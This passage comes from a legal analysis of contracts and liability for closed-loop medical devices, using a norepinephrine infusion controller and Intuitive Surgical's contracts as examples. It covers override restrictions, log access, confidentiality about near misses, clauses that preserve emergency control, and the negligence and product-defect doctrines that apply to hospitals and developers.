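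### Servicing, logs and updates

Intuitive has no duty to service a robot that has been repaired or adjusted without its approval. Under its service plan with Riverside University Health System, the company answers calls at all hours but handles repair requests only during weekday business hours, and it must respond within 24 hours. If similar terms covered a pump that failed on a Saturday night, the ward would need a spare, because the hospital's own engineer could remove the faulty pump but not repair it.

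It is still in dispute whether Intuitive may lawfully restrict outside repair. In *Larkin Community Hospital, et al. v. Intuitive Surgical Inc.*, Chhabria (2022) let a group of hospitals proceed with an antitrust claim over the restrictions, and Law360 reported that a judge certified a class of thousands of hospitals in March 2025. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit revived the repair firm's separate case. Judge Koh cited evidence that Intuitive held more than 99 per cent of the market for this kind of robot, and concluded that a jury could find the company's process for approving outside products "illusory". The court sent the case back without deciding whether the restrictions were illegal. If the hospitals win, they may get cheaper repairs and more freedom to choose who adjusts their equipment, but they would not get a right to override it during treatment, which the case does not address.

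When a contract restricts access to device logs, a hospital may be unable to determine whether a nurse or the controller raised a dose. Staff can still intervene, but they have a reason not to if they expect that they won't be able to prove what the machine did. Lee lists vendor-only access to performance logs among the warning signs in a contract. Alaap Shah, a health lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, says developers often hold the logs a hospital would need to explain a failure. Neither gives a figure for how often contracts restrict access.

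European hospitals have a stronger right to device data. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected products, including medical devices, a right to the data those products generate, provided the company can readily obtain it. Companies can still resist handing over trade secrets in some circumstances.

Software updates can change a control that staff rely on. Riverside University Health System's terms for add-on products, such as a video hub and a training simulator, release Intuitive from its service duties if a problem results from the hospital's failure to install an update or from software older than the last two major versions. For the simulator, Intuitive may "change, add, or remove functionalities or features at any time". This is fairly harmless on a simulator, but in a pump contract the same words would let the vendor move the manual control to another menu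 between shifts. Device regulation would limit such changes, but a nurse might still learn of one only when she tried to use the control.

### Usage commitments and termination

A minimum-use commitment obliges the hospital to use or buy a certain amount. The Riverside University Health System contract has no such commitment and expressly lets the county buy as little as it likes. These commitments exist elsewhere, for example when a supplier places infusion pumps in a hospital that agrees to buy the matching tubing.

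A contract's effect at the bedside depends on what its financial terms are tied to. A commitment to buy tubing gives nobody a reason to discourage overrides, because the tubing is the same in manual and automatic mode. A discount tied to hours of automatic control would give the hospital a reason, because each hour of manual control would bring it closer to losing the discount. Under Riverside's lease, the county must make fixed payments even if the robot is "unusable for any reason". This may encourage managers to use the robot more, but stopping it in the middle of an operation does not increase the payments.

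Hospital managers probably fear the vendor's right to terminate more than any other term. Riverside has 30 days to fix ordinary breaches, but if it breaks the modification ban, Intuitive may end the lease immediately on written notice. A breach of the use terms also counts as a default under the lease, and if Intuitive terminates for default, the county owes all the remaining payments, discounted at the lease's interest rate. For one robot, with 60 monthly payments of $49,017.65 and a rate of 4 per cent, that comes to about $2.7 million at the start of the lease. Intuitive would be unlikely to demand this over one night's override, but a manager who has read the clause may still prefer a strict policy.

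A vendor with remote access may also be able to stop the equipment. In Axios' *Hospitals are taking on a surgical robot "monopoly"* (2021), a hospital alleged in a lawsuit that Intuitive had remotely shut down its robot during an operation, after the hospital said it was considering another company for servicing. The surgeon reportedly had to finish by open surgery. This is only one side's account, but hospitals should rule out such shutdowns in writing, especially for a pump delivering a drug the patient cannot safely go without.

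### Confidentiality about defects

Under its contract with Intuitive, Riverside University Health System must keep the company's non-public information secret, including anything that can be derived from the robot. This duty does not cover what people can learn "simply through observation of the System and its operation", and the contract permits disclosures that the law requires.

Under similar terms, the nurse could tell colleagues that the pump sped up after she lowered the bed, because she saw it happen. Sending the pump's log to another hospital would be riskier. Federal rules require hospitals to tell the FDA and the manufacturer about deaths that a device may have caused, and to tell the manufacturer about serious injuries it may have caused, so the contract would not prevent those reports. But if the nurse corrected the dose before the patient was harmed, reporting the fault would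 be voluntary, and the exception for legally required disclosures might not cover it. Such a clause is therefore most likely to suppress reports of near misses, which could warn other hospitals before anyone is hurt.

Rules made in 2020 under the 21st Century Cures Act require developers of certified health records software to let customers discuss safety problems. These rules do not normally cover infusion pumps, so pump vendors can ask for more secrecy. A court might well refuse to enforce a clause that stopped a nurse from warning the FDA, but few nurses would want to risk being sued.

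### Can a hospital bind its staff not to override?

If a hospital did sign a contract that banned all overrides without the vendor's approval, and copied the ban into its policies, one could argue that staff would have to obey it.

1. A hospital may agree with a vendor on how its staff will use the vendor's equipment.
2. An employer may give staff reasonable instructions about equipment and discipline those who disobey.
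3. A ban on overriding the controller is an instruction about equipment.
4. The hospital may therefore forbid overrides and discipline a nurse who makes one.

Most promises hospitals make about equipment are enforceable, but American courts refuse to enforce some contract terms on grounds of public policy. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, a term is unenforceable if a public policy against enforcement clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. A vendor has a real interest in protecting its software from tampering, but it is hard to see what interest it has in keeping a patient on the wrong dose. A vendor that sued a hospital over an override that prevented a stroke would probably lose.

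The employer's power to give instructions has limits too, mainly because a nurse answers to a licensing board as well as to the hospital. If she fails to act when a patient deteriorates, the board is unlikely to excuse her because of a purchasing agreement. Her protection from dismissal is less certain. In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted that a professional code can express a public policy that protects an employee from dismissal. But it ruled against the physician who had sued, who had objected to research on a drug containing saccharin, because it found no clear mandate that forbade her to continue. A nurse with a blood pressure cuff reading of 80 and a patient at risk of bleeding would have a stronger case than one who only distrusts the software.

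A contract term that requires the controller to keep running governs treatment as well as equipment, because the controller sets the dose. Many US states restrict the corporate practice of medicine, barring companies without a medical licence from practising medicine or controlling physicians' clinical decisions. If a physician has ordered a manual range for the infusion and the contract stops the nurse from using it, a company's decision replaces the physician's.

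How much the corporate practice of medicine doctrine helps hospital staff depends on the state and on who gives the instruction. California and Texas apply the doctrine fairly strictly, while many other states let hospitals employ physicians. In *Berlin v. Sarah Bush Lincoln Health Center* (1997), the Illinois Supreme Court held that the doctrine did not prevent a licensed hospital from doing so. Staff have a stronger objection to instructions from a software vendor, which has no licence to treat anyone. The doctrine mainly protects physicians, so it helps a nurse most when a contract term would stop her from carrying out a physician's order. In Germany, the model professional code forbids physicians to take instructions on medical decisions from non-physicians.

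A hospital's best reply is that it already restricts clinical choices by limiting which drugs physicians may prescribe and expecting nurses to follow protocols. It may also have good evidence for limiting overrides. In the insulin trial by Dubois and colleagues, for example, few of the nurses' larger changes to the software's doses were justified. This is a good defence of a rule that nurses must call the physician before changing a stable patient to manual control. It is a much weaker defence of an absolute ban, since drug lists and protocols normally allow exceptions.

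A hospital can probably require its staff to follow a procedure for overriding a device, but probably cannot require them to leave it running while it visibly harms a patient. This is an inference from older rules. No court appears to have decided whether a vendor's contract can forbid a clinician from overriding a closed-loop device.

Vendors also have a selfish reason not to ban staff from overriding their devices. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs' AI angst*, describe an Alabama wrongful-death case over a heart-screening tool in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A vendor that banned overrides would give up that defence. Intuitive's terms for its add-on products similarly disclaim any part in the practice of medicine.

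### Terms that make an override costly

A contract is much more likely to make an override cost the hospital money than to forbid it. The hospital might lose a warranty or a discount, or have to pay for an inspection before the vendor restores automatic control. Because a nurse can still override the device under such a term, objections based on her duties or on corporate control of medicine are weaker. A court might make a hospital pay a $2,000 inspection fee after an override, even if it would never order the hospital to keep a dangerous controller running.

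The hospital pays the override fee and decides whether to restrict staff because of it. The sensible choice would be to pay and let nurses override as needed, but a short-sighted hospital might require a second signature before anyone leaves automatic mode, or ask managers to explain each override at a monthly budget meeting. Either rule would discourage overrides without banning them, and neither would appear in the vendor's contract. Finding the restrictions on staff therefore requires reading the hospital's policies as well as the contract.

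A court might treat a high enough charge for an override as a ban on overriding. An immediate demand for $2.7 million after a justified emergency override would be an obvious candidate. No clear line separates a penalty of that size from an ordinary fee, and no court has ruled on the question for the contracts discussed here.

### Who controls AI agents

Hospitals are now having a similar argument with the companies that build the most advanced AI models. At a Newsweek event in October 2026, Brian Anderson, chief executive of the Coalition for Health AI, which brings together health systems and technology companies, described a "standoff" between many health systems and these AI companies over "who's going to be responsible and control the agents". *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that hospitals are deeply concerned about high-risk uses, and particularly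 fear that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose patients' private information.

Anderson said that in most states the health care provider is still liable when an AI tool is involved. If so, a hospital has good reason to want control of the agent. An AI laboratory can reasonably answer that it can't hand over full control of a model that it runs on its own servers and supplies to many customers. Anderson gave no contract terms, and he was talking about software agents, not infusion pumps. A hospital can cut off an agent by cancelling its access to the record system, but if it cuts off a pump controller, the patient still needs the drug.

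He saw signs of change. Utah was considering shared liability, and Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, had bought malpractice insurance. Insurance settles who can pay for a mistake, but the parties would still have to agree on who may stop the agent.

The American Medical Association (AMA) represents physicians and naturally wants less of the blame to fall on them. Its October framework addresses what an AI agent may do and who is responsible for it, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*. In a November brief, the AMA argued that physicians should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the AI's development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). That position is hard to dispute where a contract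 or a locked setting has taken control away from the physician, but it is less persuasive where the physician had a working override and didn't use it.

### Clauses that would preserve emergency control

A hospital buying a closed-loop device could ask for terms along these lines.

- Clinicians may override, switch off or disconnect the device whenever they reasonably believe that a patient's safety requires it. Doing so is not a modification, misuse or breach, and it does not affect any warranty, fee, discount or service.
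- The vendor will not suspend, update or disable a device while it is treating a patient, except to prevent immediate harm and by a procedure that the hospital has approved. In a dispute over payment or breach, the device will keep working for at least 90 days.
- The vendor will give 30 days' notice of any update that changes the manual controls, the alarms or the fallback mode. The hospital may test the update first and return to the earlier version if the update causes a problem.
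- The hospital will receive a complete, readable copy of the device's log within 24 hours of asking, and the vendor will preserve the original after any incident.
- The hospital may connect independent monitors and alarms from an agreed list.
- Anyone at the hospital may report a suspected defect, including a near miss, to regulators, patients, patient-safety organisations and other hospitals, and may include the relevant logs with patients' identities removed.

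Urgent security fixes would need an exception to the notice period, since 30 days is a long time to leave a known weakness in a networked pump. The vendor will probably also want protection from careless overrides. The word "reasonably" provides some, and the vendor could also ask for a report after each override, as long as staff can act before writing it. The vendor should not ask for a list of permitted emergencies, because such a list would probably have left out a misplaced gauge.

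Lee recommends adding accuracy thresholds to contracts, with consequences if the system falls below them. A controller's accuracy should be measured against an independent blood-pressure reading, because the norepinephrine pump was perfectly accurate by its own sensor.

These clauses also need to override every attachment, because an emergency clause in the main agreement would give little protection if an online document could contradict it. Riverside's agreement runs to dozens of pages, with separate terms for the lease, add-on products and data, and a sample order form adds terms from Intuitive's website.

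A single hospital may have trouble getting all these terms from a dominant supplier. One of Intuitive Surgical's price quotes requires a signed agreement before the robot ships, so a hospital should negotiate before it orders. Riverside's contract includes provisions that suit a county, such as a right to end the lease if public funding fails, which suggests that the standard terms are open to some change. If a vendor refuses everything else, the hospital should insist on the emergency clause. It should then copy that clause into its own policy and make it easy for a nurse on a night shift to find and understand.

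## When the hospital is liable

Accepting the restrictions in a vendor's contract does not reduce the care a hospital owes its patients. If the patient on norepinephrine has a stroke and sues, the hospital may be liable under American law in two ways, and the patient can claim both at once. It may have to pay for its staff's negligence, which is called vicarious liability. It may also be liable for its own failures, such as never training anyone to check the gauge after moving a bed, under a doctrine called corporate negligence.

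Courts once regarded hospitals as charities and gave them immunity from negligence claims. Pennsylvania ended that immunity in 1965, and Illinois ended what remained of its own the same year.

### Negligence by the staff

To hold a hospital vicariously liable, a patient must prove that an employee was negligent while doing the hospital's work and that the negligence caused the injury. A hospital that hired well, trained well and wrote a sensible policy is still liable if a patient is injured because its nurses miscounted the sponges during an operation.

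In the norepinephrine case, the patient's lawyer would first argue that staff should have re-leveled the pressure gauge after the patient's position changed. Intensive-care nurses learn to do this, so failing to do it is probably negligent. The hospital would be liable for that negligence even if a better controller would have caught the mistake. If all the staff acted reasonably and only the software failed, the patient couldn't rely on vicarious liability, because it makes an employer liable for its employees' negligence, and software can't be negligent.

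Many hospital physicians are independent contractors, so the hospital isn't liable for them as an employer. Courts often hold it liable anyway if it presented the physician as one of its own and the patient relied on that, a rule known as apparent authority or ostensible agency. Courts disagree about how much reliance the patient has to prove. The claim should be easier for a sedated patient who was treated by whichever physician was on duty than for a patient who chose their surgeon.

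In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld a jury award against a hospital whose nurses had watched a treatment go wrong. An 18-year-old broke his leg playing college football, and the physician on emergency call put it in a plaster cast. The patient's toes swelled, turned dark and went cold. The physician notched the cast, cut it and finally split it, and the nurses saw blood and other seepage. Two weeks after the injury, the patient moved to another hospital, where surgeons eventually had to amputate the leg below the knee. The award was $150,000, less the $40,000 that the physician had paid to settle.

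The court thought the jury could reasonably find that the nurses had not checked the circulation often enough, and that skilled nurses would have known the damage would become irreversible within hours. At that point they had a duty to tell the physician and, if he did nothing, the hospital authorities. The night nurse with a cuff reading of 80 is in much the same position when the physician tells her to leave the controller on. But a vasopressor can cause harm far faster than a tight cast, so going over the physician's head helps only if she can quickly reach someone with authority at night.

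The hospital had argued that it was "powerless under the law" to command or forbid anything a physician did, because only a licensed individual may practise medicine. The court rejected that argument and held that the verdict could also rest on the hospital's failure to review the physician's work or require a consultation, which was a failure by the institution as well as by the people treating the patient.

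### The hospital's own negligence

Linda Thompson was taking an anticoagulant for heart disease when she arrived at a Pennsylvania hospital after a car accident. A general practitioner with no specific training in dosing such drugs took charge of her care. She bled into her brain and lost the use of her left side. Her lawyers argued that staff had known she was getting worse from too much anticoagulant and had done nothing. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that a hospital owes four duties directly to its patients:

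- to use reasonable care in keeping its facilities and equipment safe and adequate;
- to select and retain only competent physicians;
- to oversee everyone who practises medicine within its walls;
- to adopt and enforce adequate rules and policies.

The patient must also prove that the hospital knew, or should have known, of the defect or procedure that created the harm, and that the hospital's negligence was a substantial factor in causing it. The patient does not need to prove that a particular nurse or physician was negligent. The duty is non-delegable, so a hospital that hires a contractor to maintain its pumps is still responsible to the patient if the contractor maintains them badly.

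The court found enough evidence for a trial but did not decide whether Nason Hospital had been negligent. Two justices dissented. One, Justice Flaherty, called the new liability a "monumental and ill-advised change" that targeted hospitals because they had the money to pay damages. Many other states, though not all, recognise some form of corporate negligence, and the details vary.

A concurring opinion in a 2023 Pennsylvania Superior Court case quotes a description of corporate negligence as "systemic negligence", found in a hospital's procedures and not in the individual acts of its employees. The claim is vicarious if one nurse forgets one gauge, but corporate if nobody on the unit knows that the gauge has to stay level with the heart. Judges can disagree about which kind of claim a case involves. In the 2023 case, the trial judge kept the corporate claim from the jury, and Kunselman (2023),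 a dissenting judge, thought this was an error serious enough to reverse.

### Choosing the device and looking after it

Courts have not settled how thoroughly a hospital must investigate a device before buying it. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a case about artificial jaw joints, New Mexico's Court of Appeals asked whether a hospital should do its own research on implants, read other people's, or track how its own patients fared. The court left the question open, partly because a duty to repeat the FDA's work might raise costs and add little safety. That reasoning fits implants, which go home with the patient, better than it fits an infusion controller, which stays on the ward and logs the doses it gives. After a few months, the hospital may know more than the FDA about how the controller performs there.

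Configuration, maintenance and training are easier to judge because the hospital does this work itself or pays someone to do it. A jury could see the problem with little help if the hospital's engineers had set the controller's maximum rate at three times what any patient on the unit has needed, or had left a safety update uninstalled for a year.

Most lawsuits so far concern older software. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them outside health care. The medical cases fell into three categories.

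Some patients sued over software that manages care or resources. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, physicians using a drug-management program believed they had scheduled medication when they hadn't, allegedly because of a defective interface. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software performed administrative functions. This can matter a good deal because many states impose extra requirements on malpractice claims.

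Other cases involved software, such as the Alabama heart-screening tool, that physicians consult before making a decision. Courts compare what the physician did with what other specialists would have done.

Cases involving software inside a device are closest to the norepinephrine case. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone made an error while reprogramming an infusion pump, and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine. The defendants were physicians, a technician and the clinic. Mello and Guha found that patients who sue the developer of such a device often fail because they can point to the malfunction but not to a specific design flaw. Showing that a person entered the wrong number is simpler, which is one reason to expect claims against hospitals even when the software was partly to blame.

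In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), a report on a talk about the review, Mello predicts that a poorly performing model nobody can explain may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand. Lawyers will struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the injury. If so, a hospital that buys a PID controller instead of a neural network gets a device that is easier to check but also easier to sue over.

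The 51 decisions can't show how often hospitals lose, because many injuries never lead to a lawsuit and many lawsuits settle without a ruling on who was at fault.

Mello and Guha advise hospitals to judge each tool separately, by how likely it is to be wrong, how likely someone is to catch the error in time, how bad the harm would be if no one did, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. The norepinephrine controller does badly on the chance of catching an error and the severity of the harm. Telecare Aware's *Another icy bucket*, a summary of their journal article, lists another warning sign, "unrealistic assumptions about clinician behavior". A safety plan that depends on a nurse with two unstable patients noticing a believable wrong number seems to make such an assumption.

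Mello and Guha also suggest monitoring the riskiest tools most closely and recording which version of the software is in use. Contracts should require developers to disclose what data the model expects, how they validated it and how to audit it. In early 2024 Mello and Guha thought hospitals could get such terms because so many AI companies were competing for their business. Hospitals may have that bargaining power with a start-up selling a prediction tool, but they never had it with makers of surgical robots.

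### Training, credentialing and *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*

Credentialing, a hospital's process for deciding which clinicians may perform which procedures, was central to *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), a Washington Supreme Court case. In 2008 a urologist, Scott Bildsten, removed Fred Taylor's prostate with a da Vinci robot. Bildsten had performed 80 to 100 of these operations as open surgery but only two with the robot, both supervised. Intuitive advised surgeons to begin with simple cases, and not to operate on patients with a body mass index of 30 or more or with earlier lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such surgeries. During the operation his rectal wall tore. He was left incontinent and unable to walk without help, and he died about four years later.

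Harrison Medical Center had allowed Bildsten to use the robot alone after two supervised operations. One other Washington hospital required three, and another required four. Expert witnesses said surgeons did not become confident with the robot until they had done 150 to 250 operations. The hospital and the surgeon settled before trial. The jury then ruled for Intuitive, finding that it had not been negligent in warning the surgeon.

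The Washington Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury that Intuitive also had to warn the hospital that bought the robot. The court reasoned that a hospital cannot set safe credentialing rules for a machine without knowing its dangers. It compared the robot to an airliner, for which both the airline and the pilots need the manual.

The ruling can also hurt hospitals, because one that has received the warnings can hardly claim that it didn't know the risk. If the norepinephrine pump came with an instruction to re-level the gauge after every bed movement, and the hospital filed it in the engineering office, the patient's lawyer could use that instruction to prove the knowledge that *Thompson* requires. The state's hospital association supported Intuitive, arguing that the hospital is not in the best position to decide which procedure a patient should have.

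*Taylor* rests on the wording of Washington's product liability statute, so courts elsewhere need not follow it. Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive owed the hospital a warning, but dissented because she thought only the hospital, not the patient, could sue if Intuitive failed to give one. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, called the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster described it as an outlier that other states were unlikely to follow. A hospital's duty to credential its surgeons doesn't depend on *Taylor*'s ruling on warnings. Intuitive's lawyer had conceded that Harrison had such a duty and could not delegate it.

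### Why a hospital is not usually a seller

Patients would often prefer to sue the hospital under strict product liability, which doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, strict liability applies to a seller who is "engaged in the business of selling such a product". American courts generally regard a hospital as providing a service rather than selling the devices it uses, even when the bill lists them separately.

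The New Mexico court took this view in *Parker*, refusing to hold the hospital strictly liable for a badly designed product that the treating physician had selected. That reason is weaker for a closed-loop controller, because the hospital usually chooses which one to buy and the physician uses whatever is on the ward. Still, most courts would probably reach the same result, because the hospital neither designed the controller nor is in the business of selling it. A hospital that rewrote a controller, or trained one on its own patients' records, would run a greater risk of strict liability.

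European countries have different rules on hospital liability for defective equipment. French law makes public hospitals liable without fault when such equipment injures a patient. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a heated mattress with a faulty temperature control had burned a 13-year-old during surgery. The EU's Court of Justice held that the product liability directive then in force did not prevent the French rule. German law instead presumes a treatment error when the injury comes from a risk that the hospital could fully control, which often includes equipment failure. Once Article 26 of the AI Act applies to medical devices, a hospital's breach of it could give patients further evidence of fault.

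### What the contract changes for the patient

The patient did not sign the vendor's contract, so its terms cannot reduce what the hospital owes the patient. An indemnity clause may determine which company ultimately pays, but it is not a defence to the patient's claim. Even a release signed by the patient may not limit the hospital's liability. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had required for admission.

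Federal rules also keep responsibility with the hospital. To take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, a hospital must meet certain conditions. One of these is 42 CFR 482.12, which the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations reproduces in *Condition of participation* (2021). It makes the hospital's governing body, usually its board, responsible for all services patients receive there, including those from contractors. The board must make sure that contractors work safely and effectively, and the hospital must keep a list of the services they provide.

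A vendor that services the pumps or monitors them remotely is clearly providing a contracted service. A pump that the hospital bought without such services is better described as equipment. Equipment falls under a separate condition in the *State Operations Manual*, the inspection guide of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. That condition requires hospitals to maintain equipment at an acceptable level of safety and quality.

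The government can remove a hospital from Medicare for breaking these conditions, but courts have generally not let patients sue over the breach itself. A patient may still be able to use the conditions as evidence of what a careful hospital does, as the plaintiff in *Darling* did with the state's licensing regulations.

The contract can also become evidence against the hospital because it is a dated record, signed by an executive, of which controls the hospital agreed to give up.

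### Whether accepting an override restriction could be negligent

No court appears to have decided whether a hospital is negligent merely because it agreed to limit overrides, so any answer is an inference from the general rules.

The patient's best argument would rely on the *Thompson* duties to provide adequate equipment and adequate rules. If nurses need the vendor's approval to take a pump out of automatic mode, the pump is arguably inadequate for a drug that acts within minutes. A hospital policy that repeats the restriction is arguably an inadequate rule. The patient could easily prove that the hospital knew about the restriction because the hospital signed the contract.

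Causation would be much harder to prove. If the nurse never noticed the high dose, the restriction made no difference. The patient would need evidence that the nurse noticed it, wanted to intervene, and lost time because of the restriction. A note about the cuff reading at 02:10, a call to the vendor's support line at 02:15 and a rate change at 02:50 would be fairly persuasive.

Whether the hospital acted unreasonably also depends on what it would have cost to refuse. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that failing to take a precaution is negligent if

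B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emergency clause would have added $20,000 to the price over five years and would have removed a 1 per cent chance of a $5 million injury. P × L is $50,000, so the hospital should have paid. If the chance was only 0.2 per cent, P × L is $10,000 and signing without the clause was reasonable. Jurors seldom hear this formula, and a hospital would struggle to estimate P. But the example suggests that even a small risk can justify a modest price for the clause.

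The court in *Darling* held that common practice is relevant but never conclusive, so it may not be enough for the hospital to show that every hospital signs such terms. The court quoted another of Hand's opinions, about tugboats without working radios, in which he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind available technology. The hospital might also argue that no vendor would sell it a controller on better terms. That argument is stronger for a device with no substitute, but nurses can still adjust norepinephrine by hand, and most hospitals do it that way.

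The hospital's strongest defence would be that the restriction protected patients from bad overrides. But that hardly justifies making a nurse phone the vendor, which can't see the patient, instead of phoning the physician.

### The Joint Commission's guidance as evidence

The Joint Commission, which is the main private accreditor of American hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* recommends that hospitals set up formal oversight of their AI tools and keep the board informed about results and possible harm. It says that before buying a tool, hospitals should ask the vendor how it tested the tool and discuss in the contract negotiations who will monitor it. After the purchase, they should monitor the tool locally, checking more often when it informs or drives clinical decisions, and train users for their specific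 roles. The guidance also advises hospitals to handle AI near misses like other safety events and to share them confidentially through an independent organisation.

*Darling* shows how a court might use the AI guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI. The jury in that case saw accreditation standards, licensing regulations and the hospital's own bylaws. These helped it decide what was feasible and what the hospital should have known, but did not settle the standard of care. The AI guidance is weaker evidence because it is voluntary and the two organizations call it "initial" and "high-level". It also sets no rule for overrides or shutdown, and its definition of AI tools, based on predictive and generative methods, may leave out a pump run by a PID controller. It should carry more weight if most hospitals come to follow it.

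A voluntary certification followed in June 2026. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey system, announced in July that it was the first to earn it. The process took three weeks, Healthcare Dive reported, though the system had used its own governance framework for four years. The certification assesses a hospital's governance, monitoring and training but does not evaluate individual products, according to Hooper Lundy's *Joint Commission Launches AI Governance Certification for Health Care* (2026), so it would do little to prove that a particular infusion controller was safe. It might even count against a hospital that had promised to monitor its AI and then ignored the logs.

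### A hospital that knew about repeated overrides

Suppose a unit's pump logs show 40 overrides in three months. In 30 of them, a nurse lowered the dose within half an hour of moving the bed. The unit's manager sends the figures to the hospital's device committee, which notes them, keeps the controllers running and changes nothing else. A month later, a patient has a stroke after the same error.

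The committee's figures showed that nurses lowered the dose 30 times after bed movements, which points clearly to the gauge. Because the committee had those figures, the patient could prove that the hospital knew, or at least should have known, about the defect that caused the harm. The number of overrides alone would prove little, because a hospital could reasonably wonder whether its nurses were the problem. In the insulin trial by Dubois and colleagues, most of the nurses' larger changes were unjustified.

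The hospital was probably negligent in keeping the controllers running without doing anything else to protect patients. Keeping them running was not necessarily negligent in itself, because manual control has its own risks. But the hospital could have mounted the gauges so that they moved with the patients, or required a cuff reading after every bed movement. Either precaution would have cost little and would probably have prevented this stroke. The hospital may also be vicariously liable if the nurse on duty should have re-levelled the gauge. If she had tried to take over and a policy had stopped her, she might not be negligent, and the patient would rely on the claim against the hospital itself.

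The patient has a much weaker claim against the hospital if the stroke followed a lost connection between the software and the pump, because the hospital knew only about the gauge problem. The patient could still argue that 40 overrides should have led to a full inspection, which would have found the bad connection too.

A hospital that doesn't count overrides may still be liable, because a court may ask what it should have known. The patient would argue that a careful hospital reads the logs of a device that controls a dangerous drug, and could cite the Joint Commission's guidance. If only the vendor can read the logs, the patient could add that the hospital was careless to buy the controller on those terms.

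Proving what the committee knew may still be difficult. Many states keep peer-review records out of malpractice trials, and the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects material a hospital prepares for a patient-safety organisation. The Act does not cover original records such as the patient's chart, and the pump's log should normally be outside it too. The patient's lawyer might have to reconstruct the 30 bed movements from the logs and charts without seeing the committee's minutes.

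## When the developer is liable

The patient who had a stroke on norepinephrine can also sue the company that designed the controller, even without a contract between them. In most American states, the patient can claim that the company was careless, that the product was defective, or both. A defect claim is usually easier to win in principle because the patient doesn't have to prove carelessness. In practice, the company may know far more than anyone else about how the device works, which can make a defect hard to prove, and federal law may block the claim.

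### Three kinds of defect

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a 1998 summary of American product liability law that many courts follow, divides defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the company's own design, such as a cracked emergency button on one pump. A design defect exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A warning defect exists when reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

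Software rarely has a manufacturing defect, because every copy normally runs as the programmer wrote it. A bug that appears in every copy is a design defect. An installer who loaded the wrong version on a single pump could still create a manufacturing defect.

| Problem with the override | Design claim | Manufacturing claim | Warning claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing: nobody can end automatic control without stopping the drug | Strong, if a separate control was practical | Only if this unit lacked a control that the design included | Weak, because a warning gives the nurse nothing to press |
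| Slow: she must work through five menus | Depends on whether the delay caused harm | Possible, if a fault in this unit delayed the command | Useful if the manual understated the delay |
| Hidden: the control exists but has no clear label | Strong, if users in testing failed to find it | Unlikely | Strong, if the instructions left it out |
| Unsafe: pressing "stop" also cuts off the drug | Strong, if the pump could have switched to a preset rate | Possible, if this unit switched to the wrong rate | Strong, if the screen did not show the result |

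A slow override is probably the hardest to sue over. If the controller has overdosed a patient for an hour, three more minutes spent getting through the menus are unlikely to have caused the patient's stroke. But that delay could matter a great deal if the controller has wrongly cut off the norepinephrine. In the earlier illustration, the patient's blood pressure fell from 70 to 57.5 mmHg in two minutes.

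The nurse may also never have reached for the control. In that case, a better override would not have prevented the harm, so a careful lawyer for the patient would also plead a different design claim, such as the controller's failure to compare the arterial reading with a cuff reading.

A developer can still be liable for an unsafe control even if the manual is clear. Under the Restatement, a company that can reasonably design a danger out of a product should normally do so instead of warning about it. Law360's *AI in the Operating Room* (2024), an article by defence lawyers, advises device companies to provide training sessions as well as full instructions, and notes that juries usually decide whether a warning was adequate. It also suggests that AI devices show a confidence rating with each recommendation. That could help a surgeon choose between options, but if a misplaced gauge sends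 a clean signal, the controller would probably report high confidence in the wrong dose.

Whether an override is defective can also depend on the condition of the person using it. *Liability Risk For AI In Medical Devices Demands Greater Care* (Kaplan and Pallier, 2025) cites *Dalton v. Animas* (2012), in which a federal court in Kentucky held that an insulin pump company had to consider that low blood sugar can impair a user's thinking. An override that works only for someone who is thinking clearly could therefore be defective on an insulin pump, though the same override might be acceptable on a machine that only trained nurses operate.

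### The reasonable alternative design

To prove a design defect in most states, the patient must describe a practical alternative design that the company could have used when it sold the device and that would have made the device safer overall. An engineer usually does this as an expert witness. Kaplan and Pallier advise companies to be able to show that no feasible change would have reduced the harm without introducing other risks.

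Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sold 10,000 norepinephrine controllers whose only emergency control stopped the pump. For $60 a pump, or $600,000 in total, it could have added a separate button that ended automatic adjustment and switched to the preset rate. Over the life of the pumps, the button would have prevented five strokes, with an average loss of $1 million. Nurses would also have pressed it when the controller was right, causing one injury with the same loss. The net benefit after paying for the buttons is $3.4 million, so the company should have added the button. If mistaken takeovers had caused five injuries, the button would have had no net benefit and the design claim would fail. The company could cite the insulin trial by Dubois and colleagues as evidence that many takeovers are mistaken.

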